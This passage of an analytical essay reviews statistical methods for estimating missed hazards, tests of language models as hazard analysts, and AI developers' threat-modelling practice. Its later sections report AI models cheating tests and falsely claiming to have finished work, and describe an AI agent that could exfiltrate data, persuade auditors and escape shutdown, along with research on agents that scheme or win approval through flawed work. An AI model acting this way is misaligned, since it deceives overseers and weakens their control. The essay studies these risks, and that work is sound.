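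In the simulations, Chapman's version usually led to better decisions than never reinspecting, which is what most companies did. That is a weak standard of comparison, and the decisions were often right less than 70 per cent of the time. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* also reports that widely used estimates from 1951 are often too small.

### Tests on documents with known defects

Simulations depend on what the researcher assumes about inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) instead used data from two experiments in which software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read requirements documents. Six to eight people inspected each of the eight documents, which had 15 to 29 known defects each. The researchers formed virtual teams from these inspectors, estimated the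 total number of defects from each team's findings and compared the estimate with the known number.

With two inspectors, the standard formula had a median error of −45 per cent, so a typical estimate was a little over half the true number. Two other estimators had median errors of −36 and −52 per cent. With three inspectors, these median errors shrank to between −28 and −34 per cent. With four or five, methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5 to 16 per cent. Briand and colleagues therefore advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors unless it has a record of working in the same setting. Some methods also occasionally produced large overestimates, including one for a team of three that was 15 times the true number.

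The real errors may be larger than these. The known defects were the ones that people had made or found while developing the documents, and the researchers then put them back in. If the documents also had defects that nobody noticed, the true totals were higher and the estimates were further below them.

The defence project had only two teams. If its final estimate of 46.9 was also 45 per cent too low, the true total was about 85 hazards. Briand and colleagues tried correcting estimates this way, scaling them up by the usual error on past documents, and found that it didn't work for teams of two or three. The error varied too much between documents, so estimates that had been far too low were still too low after the correction, and estimates that had been nearly right became too high. Scaling up estimates also increases their scatter by the same factor.

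A simpler method is to ask inspectors what share of the defects they have found. In another study, the median error of such guesses was zero. A median of zero is compatible with large errors in both directions, so an individual guess may still be unreliable. The result is still better than one would expect, given that the mechanics failed to notice the missing branches of a fault tree.

### What turns up only once

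Capture-recapture compares whole lists, but when a system is in testing or operation, problems turn up one at a time, and some recur many times. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new type is the number of types seen only once divided by the total number of reports. In an invented example, a company has 500 reports of near misses at its storage tanks. They fall into 40 types, ten of which have occurred only once, so the estimate is 10/500, or 2 per cent.

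Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive it by leaving out one observation at a time. Here, that means removing each report in turn and checking whether its type appears among the others. It does for 490 of the reports. Each of the other ten would have been a new type if it had arrived last. The share of such reports, 10 in 500, is a good guide to the chance that the next report will be of a new type.

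This works for any number of types, however common each is, provided the reports are independent draws from the same source. The average squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of reports, so with 500 reports the typical error could be up to about 4.5 percentage points. This is a worst case, but it is large compared with an estimate of 2 per cent, and safety engineers often care about much rarer events.

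Software testers can use the method even when they have found no errors, by counting something else that tests reveal, such as which parts of the program have run. An input that exposed the first error would also count as a discovery, so the chance that the next test exposes an error is at most the chance that it reveals anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this as an upper bound on the remaining risk.

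*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* takes a related approach, calculating an upper limit on the chance that a test session will show a new kind of failure. Testers can read off this limit at any point during testing. A language model sorted the failures into 451 categories, and the limit held at least 95 per cent of the time, as intended. The limit is more useful than a statement that testing found nothing new, but it is of little use for sessions unlike those tested, or for failures that nobody recognised as failures.

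A low chance of discovering a new hazard also doesn't mean that few remain. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?" A program may have a thousand undiscovered bugs, each so rare that users will probably not meet a new one this month. Good-Turing estimates the chance of meeting a new bug, not the number that remain.

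Predictions further ahead are harder. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he might find on a return trip. The classical formula works reasonably well if the second trip is no longer than the first. For a longer trip, small changes in the counts greatly change the result. Other methods work for a second trip several times as long as the first, but Eriksson cites a proof that this multiple can grow only with the logarithm of the number of specimens from the first trip, unless one assumes a particular pattern among the rare species. A year of near-miss reports can therefore support a forecast for the next year and perhaps a few more, but hardly for the thirty years the plant will run.

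Eriksson also gives an example in which prediction is hopeless. All the animals live in a single cave, so an expedition discovers either all of them or none. Expeditions that have missed the cave have no evidence of how many animals are in it. For the storage tanks, the equivalent of the cave might be the first maintenance shutdown. If the company has never emptied a tank to repair it, doing so could produce a dozen new kinds of near miss, and the 500 reports would contain no sign of them.

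### Hazards that no search would find

The cave could also be a hazard that the people or programs doing the search cannot think of. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system has 100 hazards and a safety team asks an AI model to list them. Models of this family can conceive of only 60 of the hazards, and each run finds each of those 60 with probability 0.9. The team runs the model twice. Each run lists 0.9 × 60 = 54 hazards, and on average the two lists share 0.9 × 0.9 × 60 = 48.6. The estimate is

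54 × 54 / 48.6 = 60.

The two runs together list about 59 hazards, so the team concludes that its list is 99 per cent complete, when it is actually 59 per cent complete. The estimate misses the other 40 hazards because they appear on neither run's list and so don't affect the overlap. More runs will only make the team more confident that the total is 60. Methods that allow for hazards that are hard to find don't help either, since a hazard that no run ever finds has no effect on the data.

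A second model from a different family would help if its blind spots were unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each model is capable of identifying 60 hazards, and 36 of these are the same for both, as expected by chance. The two lists then share about 29 hazards, and the estimate is 100, which is correct. If 50 are the same for both, the lists share 40.5 and the estimate is 72. There is evidence that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so the second case is probably more realistic. People with the same training who follow the same standard have a similar problem.

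Real data cannot show which case applies. At the end of the defence project, 35 hazards were in both logs, 5 only in Contractor 1's and 6 only in Contractor 2's. If the searches were independent, the number in neither log is 5 × 6 / 35, or about 0.9. If the odds of Contractor 2 finding a hazard were ten times higher for hazards that Contractor 1 had found than for those it had missed, the number is about 9, and if they were 50 times higher, it is about 43. All three estimates fit the logs exactly, because they differ only in the number of hazards that neither contractor recorded.

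*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) points out that every estimate of this kind depends on an assumption that analysts cannot test with the data, and that models that fit the same data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. It concludes that analysts who cannot find an appropriate assumption should not produce an estimate.

Statisticians usually rely on one of two assumptions, according to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024). The first is that the searches are independent among items of the same kind. An analyst could apply this by making separate estimates for electrical hazards, maintenance hazards and so on. This accounts for differences in how easily hazards are found, but only those the analyst has thought to measure. The second assumption requires several lists and allows some dependence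 between them, but not the most complicated kind, which involves all the lists at once. With more than three lists, it is hard to interpret this assumption in practice, and so to judge whether it is true.

*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) argues that when some items are easier to find than others, analysts should estimate only the number that have a reasonable chance of appearing on a list, not the true total. In the invented example that number is 60, and the formula estimates it correctly. This resembles relative completeness, except that the estimate is relative to what the searchers can imagine rather than to a model of the system. It would be a mistake to treat the 60 as the total number of hazards in the system.

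### What the count leaves out

Capture-recapture can therefore show that a list is incomplete, but not that it is complete. Comparing the logs reveals some omissions without the formula. At the end of the defence project, the Ministry of Defence told the winning contractor about some of the hazards it had potentially missed. If two lists overlap little, the pooled list is probably incomplete too, as long as the matching is sound and the teams hadn't divided the work between them. If they overlap heavily, there may be few hazards left to find, or both teams may have missed the same ones.

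The formula also gives every hazard the same weight. The 0.9 of a hazard estimated to remain at the end of the defence project could be a loose handrail or an explosion. Unfound hazards may well be worse than average if Baybutt is right that accidents requiring several failures are hard to think of.

An analyst who tried to solve this by applying the formula only to hazards that could cause a catastrophe would have few to count, and in the NASA documents large errors were more common when there were few defects. The teams would also have to agree on which hazards are catastrophic. The two defence contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. Seven of the others differed by one grade, three differed by two, and the last two were "negligible" in one log and "catastrophic" in the other. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one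 contractor's use of more toxic materials. Even so, if an analyst had counted only catastrophic hazards, the last two hazards would have been on one list but not the other, and the formula would have treated them as hazards that one contractor had missed.

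## Tests of language models as hazard analysts

The AI model that could identify only 60 of a system's 100 hazards was hypothetical, but researchers have tested real language models as hazard analysts, mostly on cars, aircraft, chemical plants and telecommunications networks. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. It finds that models quickly produce useful candidates for a hazard list but miss rare hazards and write generic or duplicate entries.

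In an early test, Diemert and Weber sorted a model's answers into correct and useful, correct but not useful, and incorrect (*Can Large Language Models Assist in Hazard Analysis?*, 2023). Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues report that fewer than half of those answers were correct (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025).

An engineer who wants to use such a model needs to know its recall and how many of the items it lists are wrong. It would also help to know whether it ever finds a valid hazard that the experts missed.

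### Plausible worksheets

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping diagram and prompt. They then compared the HAZOP worksheets each model wrote with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid.

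The two results are probably compatible because HAZOP worksheets consist largely of stock phrases. On the storage tank, a similarity score would barely distinguish "inlet valve jams open, tank overflows" from "inlet valve jams shut, tank overflows" because they differ by one word, even though the second makes no sense.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the validity rates in the study, a list of that length would contain 7 to 13 valid scenarios, and an engineer would have to read all 34 to find them. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures, which designers normally use as a last resort. But a worksheet from the cheapest model cost about one cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

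Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much better results when they used GPT-4o to apply STPA to the aircraft wheel brake that Leveson and Thomas use as an example in the *STPA Handbook*. They gave the model a picture of the control structure, a list of losses and hazards, and some examples, and asked it to write 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. The model also wrote 50 scenarios that could lead to a loss, and the annotators judged 49 correct and useful and none incorrect.

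The annotators seem to have been generous. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from other examples in the Handbook, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned hazards of this kind, and the annotators accepted all 22. In one of them, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues correctly point out that STPA allows a scenario to lead to a hazard without an unsafe control action, but the satellite scenario is no use to a team designing aircraft brakes.

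The experiment also doesn't measure recall. The 78 per cent success rate is the share of the output worth keeping. The number 50 came from the prompt, and the annotators judged what the model wrote without checking which of the Handbook's own unsafe control actions it had left out.

In a second experiment, the model did find something the experts had missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked it which hazards could lead to which losses, for 75 pairs from five Handbook systems. It found every link in the Handbook and proposed others. In the radiotherapy example, only half of its links matched the Handbook's, but at least one of the extra links was right. The Handbook hadn't connected a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". Linking two listed items is much easier than thinking of a new hazard, but the case shows that scoring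 a model against the experts' list can count a valid addition as a mistake.

*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), a study of security in open mobile networks, deals with this more sensibly. Two of its authors labelled the model's attacks, defences and preventive measures, then put those missing from the human baseline into a separate class. An expert can then judge the additions on their merits.

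### When the prompt already contains the hazard

Some tests that sound like hazard identification start with a hazard that has already been identified. The largest, in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 3,000 cases from real car projects. All of them concern one malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force or torque. The model receives the malfunction and the hazard, along with details such as the road, the weather and the vehicles' speeds. It must then describe the resulting event, say who is at risk, and rate the risk. The test covered nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The results show how a model analyses a hazard it is given, but they can't show whether it would have thought of the malfunction itself.

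Another language model scored the descriptions against those of the engineers. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but their best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.2 out of 1. Wu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to missing context, such as bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. The benchmark may have caused some of these errors by leaving details out of the scenarios given to the models. In one published example, the engineers' description has the car going downhill, but the scenario printed with it doesn't mention a slope.

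The models' risk ratings are more worrying. The automotive standard derives a safety class from how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The lowest result, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough. When the prompt included three worked examples, the models wrongly gave this rating to 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had put in a higher class. When Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41 per cent. A hazard can therefore be on the list and still receive no special attention, as happened with the fuel leak in the Nimrod's hazard log. Simple hand-written rules chose the safety class better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

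Security researchers have run similar tests with STRIDE, a scheme that sorts threats into six types, such as tampering and denial of service. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on classifying threats to 5G networks, and the highest accuracy was 72 per cent. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not by enough to make them reliable. Recall in these experiments is the share of already listed threats that a model assigns to the right type, so a model with perfect recall could still be poor at finding new threats.

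FMEA is the most common subject in the review by Gangopadhyay and colleagues, covered by 29 of the 90 papers. Another review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), reports that language models speed up drafting and suggest new failure modes, but rate the severity, frequency and detectability of failures inconsistently. It concludes that people have to validate the output. New suggestions could help make an analysis more complete, but a suggestion is evidence of a missed hazard only after an expert has confirmed it.

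### Asking the same question again

Because a query costs little, an engineer can ask a model several times and combine the answers. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) measured how much this helps. They gave four models descriptions of 100 patented systems and asked for the control-related components, such as sensors and actuators, which an analyst needs for STPA. They worded the question in up to four ways and merged the answers.

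A single query found 65.6 per cent of the components on average. If each query independently had that chance of finding each component, *n* queries would find an average share of 1 − 0.344ⁿ. The table compares this prediction with the published averages.

| Queries | Predicted recall | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 | 96% | 91% | 22% |
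| 4 | 99% | 92% | 17% |

The second query helps as much as an independent one would, but the next two help much less. After four queries, about 8 per cent of the components are still missing, compared with a prediction of 1.4 per cent. Chen and Fleming attribute the plateau to the ambiguity of natural language. One would also expect a plateau if some components are hard to find however the question is worded.

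Precision, the share of entries that are correct, falls because each query adds wrong entries and new names for components already on the list. "Front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" may be the same device, a problem the auditors also had when matching two contractors' hazard logs. Chen and Fleming used further queries to vote on each entry and merge duplicates, which raised precision to 74 per cent but left recall at 81 per cent. They give 92 per cent recall and 74 per cent precision together as the limits of their method, but no single configuration achieves both on average.

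The task should also be easier with patents than in hazard identification, because Chen and Fleming assume that each document contains everything relevant. But a hazard such as the wrong liquid in the tank may not appear in any document about the system.

Once the components are known, software lists every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and unsafe mode. This increased the average number of cases per patent from 4 to 111. But if a component is missing at the start, all its combinations are missing too. For example, a system with three sensors, two controllers, two actuators and four unsafe modes has 48 combinations. If the model overlooks one sensor, the software produces a list of 32 that looks just as systematic.

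Using models from several companies helps only if they miss different things. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models from different developers 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models almost always noticed when one sensor exceeded its limit, but they consistently gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high together and each was below its own limit. The test concerns monitoring rather than drawing up a list of hazards, and whether each case deserved a warning is debatable. If Iqbal is right that they did, the models all missed hazards that involve combinations, which Baybutt thought human teams were also likely to overlook.

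Shared omissions also affect studies in which models mark each other's work. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that draws attack trees, which resemble fault trees but start from an attacker's goal. A panel of language models rated the results, and another model challenged the ratings. The authors acknowledge that this review would not catch a blind spot shared by both model families, and they rely on human experts for the final check. They did not measure how often the tool invents threats.

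### A slot for every unsafe action

Software can at least stop a model from skipping a question. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that does this. The language model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The software then creates a slot for every combination of a controller, one of its actions and one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. For each unsafe control action, the software creates another slot for a safety constraint. Automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording and unverified references to standards. If they find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF for distribution unless an engineer overrides it and gives a written reason.

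Tetteh and colleagues call this "completeness by construction". The list is complete relative to the control structure, but the language model wrote that structure. Suppose the model draws the tank with two controllers, a level controller that can open or shut the inlet valve and a high-level trip that can cut the power. The software creates four slots for each of the three actions, 12 in all, and the model fills them. If the model left out the driver who couples the hose, the list has no slot for coupling the wrong tanker, and a reviewer who checks the slots will find none empty.

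A slot also holds only one unsafe control action, so an entry about a full tank can hide the fact that an entry about the wrong tanker is missing. The same can happen when people do STPA by hand.

A filled slot doesn't guarantee that the model considered the question properly. DeepSeek V3 gave unusable, cut-off answers for eight slots, and the software recorded them as "not applicable" and left a trace in the log. In another analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 found an unsafe control action for all 156 slots. This is a little suspicious, because "lasting too long" hardly applies to a command that takes effect at once.

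Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on three conventional systems: automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. The table's last column is the number of unsafe control actions divided by four. This assumes that the published counts include slots marked "not applicable", as the totals suggest.

| Model | Unsafe control actions per system | Actions in the control structure |
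|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 46 |

All five models had the same system descriptions, and the software made each fill every slot. The fourfold difference comes from the control structures, which the models wrote freely. Some of the difference may be harmless, since one model can split "apply the brakes" into several commands where another keeps it as one. But an engineer who had only GPT-4o's analysis would see every slot filled and could not tell that another model had found four times as many actions to examine.

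### The tool's analysis of itself

The question in the study's title refers to the tool, which can also fail in ways that affect safety, for instance by citing a standard that doesn't exist or keeping no record of which model wrote what. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools as a class and derived eight governance principles, such as logging every call to the model and treating the system description as untrusted. They also list 21 tool principles for writing an analysis, such as considering all four types of unsafe control action and not inventing terminology.

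They then ran the tool on a description of its own design and counted how many of the 29 principles appeared in the output. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 tool principles and all 8 governance principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini recovered 12 and 3. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that a capable model can derive the principles from the design, and that the limiting factor is the model's ability.

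The prompt contained all 29 principles, and several even specify the unsafe control action to report, such as a run that nobody can reproduce because the tool didn't record its configuration. A program then searched the output for matching keywords. The stronger models may have been better at deriving the principles or at following a long prompt.

Two control experiments make simple copying a less likely explanation. With the same prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced none of the eight governance principles when they analysed the brakes, the pump and the drone, so they weren't repeating the principles for every system. When the same pair analysed the tool with no principles in the prompt, they produced six of the eight, compared with three when the prompt contained all 29. The averages over three runs were 4.7 and 3. This second result is better evidence than the perfect score that the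 principles follow from the tool's design, because the models had not been given the answers.

In an exploratory run, the governance score rose to 8 of 8 only with the fullest set of principles in the prompt. Tetteh and colleagues report that this rise disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. A longer description of the tool, with more detail but no new components, raised the score from 3 to 8. Another language model that judged the same outputs agreed only moderately with the keyword search.

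Tetteh and colleagues repeated the self-analysis on a code-review tool, and the stronger pair again recovered all eight governance principles. The tool's description didn't mention audit logs or the pinning of model versions, but the prompt still did, so the result is weaker support than it first appears.

The tool principles raised the models' average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to tempt them into mistakes such as inventing a citation or dropping a type of unsafe action. A general list of principles about being helpful and harmless made almost no difference. This is a good reason to include the tool principles in a prompt, although the experiment doesn't measure how many hazards the models find.

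A perfect score on the 29 principles would not show whether an analysis had found hazards outside them, because the keyword search detects only those 29. For example, the language model may leave a controller out of the control structure. None of the eight governance principles covers this hazard, and the closest tool principle is to ask the engineer after each section whether any items should be added. A self-analysis could therefore score 8 out of 8 without mentioning the hazard, and mentioning it would not raise the score.

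For the same reason, the perfect score doesn't show that the list of governance principles has stopped growing. Tetteh and colleagues suggest that it has, because running the tool on itself returns only the existing eight. But a search limited to known principles could not have found a new one. They concede that a finer instrument might reveal further hazards, and that practising safety engineers have yet to score the same analyses independently.

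### Hazards the model has not read about

As in the experiments with human teams, recall against a human list does not measure shared omissions. With language models, the list may also be in the training data. The *STPA Handbook* is free to download, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have learned from it, although they found its answers largely different from the examples in the prompt. A model that has memorized a published analysis of an aircraft brake may do much worse on a brake that nobody has written about. The cases in *SAFARI* came from companies' own projects, so they are less likely to be in the models' training data, but the dataset is now public.

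A more informative test would use accidents that happened after the model's training data ends. Researchers would give the model the design documents available before the accident, without internet access, and ask it to list the hazards. They would then check whether the list includes what went wrong. Because the list is checked against an actual accident instead of another analyst's list, the test can include hazards that the original analysts missed. If the original hazard log survives, researchers can score it the same way and compare the model with those analysts.

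Researchers running such a test should limit the length of the model's list or count the invalid entries, because a model that lists 2,000 hazards will probably include the right one. They should decide in advance how specific a match has to be, since the verdict on a case like Fukushima depends on it. Someone who doesn't know about the accident should choose the documents, because a person who knows what happened may pick the one drawing that reveals it. Serious accidents with usable records are rare, so a score might be based on a dozen cases.

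Withholding known hazards is easier to arrange. Researchers can take an unpublished system, or build a new one, and remove every mention of certain hazards from the material they give the model. They then know how many hazards are missing, as Fischhoff and colleagues did when they pruned the fault tree for the car. This method tests only for hazards that somebody has already thought of, but it distinguishes finding a hazard from repeating one that the model has read about.

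*GARAGE* (2026) carries out part of this test on attacks against vehicles. The models could consult a database of known attacks, but the researchers had removed the case being tested, so the models had to reconstruct it from attacks on other vehicles. Across 320 runs, commercial models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT 5.2 averaged 59 out of 100 for the attack paths they produced, and open-weight models averaged 39. This suggests that models can apply some knowledge about one vehicle to another. But they may have already seen the removed attacks in their training data.

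Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose to go further by testing models on medical devices that are unpublished or built for the purpose, and comparing the results with experts' analyses. They have outlined this evaluation but not carried it out. Neither their plan nor *GARAGE* is designed around accidents that happened after a model's training cutoff. A test that used such accidents would need a steady supply of new ones, because the investigation reports used to test one model are likely to be in the training data of the next.

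## Threat models for future AI systems when an AI drafts them

Investigators can eventually compare a plant's hazard list with the accidents the plant has had. A developer about to train a new AI system has no such record, and it needs a threat model early to choose which tests to build. Until the system exists, outsiders can examine little except how the developer looked for hazards.

### How developers look for hazards

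The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers a company watches for, how it tests its models, and what it will do if a model passes a given level of capability. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions, exercises with experts and forecasting, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. Workshops are a reasonable start for a system with no predecessors, but a reviewer can't tell from a conversation among experts which questions nobody asked, as they could from a complete HAZOP record.

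Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company commits to a process for finding kinds of risk not yet identified. Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of what to look for, would count. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on this criterion. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process for doing so.

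The table gives each company's score for risk identification as a whole, which also covers known risks and how they could lead to harm.

| Company | Risk identification as a whole |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% |
| Anthropic | 26% |
| Meta | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% |
| xAI | 22% |
| G42 | 17% |
| NVIDIA | 14% |
| Magic | 12% |
| Amazon | 11% |
| Microsoft | 7% |
| Naver | 7% |
| Cohere | 7% |

These scores measure only written promises. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for anything outside the frameworks, such as the open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic described in 2022, because an outsider can't tell whether a company still does it. A company could therefore search hard for new hazards and still score zero. Anthropic has also replaced the framework they scored. Even so, it is striking that none of the twelve companies made this commitment.

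The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) included an entry for "unknown unknowns", but the second version (2025) does not. OpenAI now tracks three areas of capability most closely (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and studies five others that it considers less mature or less direct threats. It explains why it reclassified or dropped persuasion, autonomy and nuclear risks, but doesn't mention unknown unknowns in that explanation.

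The new criteria would make such an entry hard to keep. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and measure the capability involved. Nobody can do either for a hazard they haven't thought of. The rule is sensible for setting thresholds, but OpenAI could still have assigned staff to look for risks outside the categories and report what they found. It does promise to review the categories periodically and when it learns significant new information.

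OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, doesn't restore the entry. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks but names no method. The framework lists four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its definition covers "foreseeable and material" risks, so a risk that nobody foresaw arguably falls outside the document.

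This may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the accompanying changes to the company's practices included stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework to classify the company's newest model.

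The available techniques are also part of the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unknown risks and complex interactions among the things that existing techniques capture poorly. Ziosi and colleagues also think many frameworks pay too much attention to what a model can do and too little to what it can access and where people use it. Several published catalogues of AI risks can help developers reduce blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that a catalogue may give a misleading sense of completeness.

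### What STPA added

Mylius applied STPA, a systematic method, to an imagined deployment that other researchers had already used to sketch a safety case. In it, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy, and uses automated monitors and human auditors to oversee it. Mylius concentrated on the hazard of the agent sending confidential material out of the company. He drew a control structure that included people and teams as well as software, then looked for ways each command could be unsafe.

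Some of the causes he found were technical. For example, a software bug might make a reset fail, with no check to confirm that it had worked. Others involved people. An auditor might be too easily persuaded, or the responsible team might notice an incident but delay shutting the agent down because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. Testing the model alone would not reveal this last cause, because the model could behave the same way at a better-managed company.

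It is harder to tell how many of these causes other methods would have missed. The safety case was a sketch and wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius worked out scenarios for only four unsafe control actions, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also began with 18 hazards from a threat model he assumed already existed. His analysis explains how those hazards could arise, so any hazard missing from the 18 was probably still missing at the end, though he expects the scenarios to suggest additions to threat models.

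To show how much work the analysis takes, he cites a pilot study at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He also points out that STPA breaks the work into small tasks that leave a written record, so a language model could do more of it than of an open-ended discussion.

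It is unclear whether any developer already has an AI draft its threat models or safety assessments. OpenAI says it gathers information for its threat models from its own teams and outside experts, and that a group of company leaders reviews and approves the result, which leaves open whether a person or a model wrote the draft. AI agents already do some of the related research, such as building test environments and monitoring other models for misbehaviour.

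### A convincing assessment that is wrong

Many researchers hope that AI agents will take over more and more of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

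In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps researchers study the next. At first the agents run experiments, while people choose the research directions and judge the evidence. Later the agents propose directions and increasingly write the conclusions. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it isn't strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Before deploying the agent, the developer needs this assessment to show a low risk and to estimate that risk accurately.

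Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about an assessment that everyone finds convincing but that is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the work and that the researchers fail to find a way to align the next agent and know that they have failed.

They trace this danger to tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People find it hard to define what a picture of a bus looks like, but they recognise one reliably, so they can train a model to do the same. It is much harder to judge whether an experiment on a small, safe model reveals anything about a large and dangerous one. If people often misjudge this, a model trained on their ratings learns to make errors that they approve of.

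Combining evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rest on the same assumption about how such agents work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of scheming start at even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is still a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, which would make the papers worthless and leave the odds at even. The probability is then about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher, although none of the papers contains a mistake beyond that assumption.

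In a footnote, they name steering a body of research as another task of this kind. It includes judging "whether the research corpus is sufficiently broad", which is very close to Ladkin's completeness question, and they count this among the things people judge badly.

Evidence from current models gives the argument only modest support. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Models do produce work that only looks finished, but the developers could catch every case because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures don't show what happens in the harder case, when nobody knows the right answer.

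One can also dispute the claim that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think such corrections would come too late for alignment, since a developer that trusts an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument seems right for failures that are catastrophic the first time, but it is less convincing for milder ones, which developers do catch in limited use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Bowkis and colleagues themselves observe that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

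### From errors to omissions

They give five reasons why people will find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. Apart from the footnote on breadth, they write about mistaken results and conclusions, and they don't discuss hazard lists. Applying their reasons to missing hazards is therefore an inference, and some apply better than others.

**Optimisation for approval.** Training rewards research that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive are those the judges overlook. Omissions are probably more likely to survive than other errors, since a reviewer must think of a missing entry to penalise it. Suppose reviewers rate 1,000 drafts of the storage tank's hazard list, and none of them has thought of the wrong liquid as a hazard. Drafts that include it get no extra credit, and score slightly lower whenever a reviewer finds the entry far-fetched.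 The model gradually learns to leave it out, without anyone intending it to.

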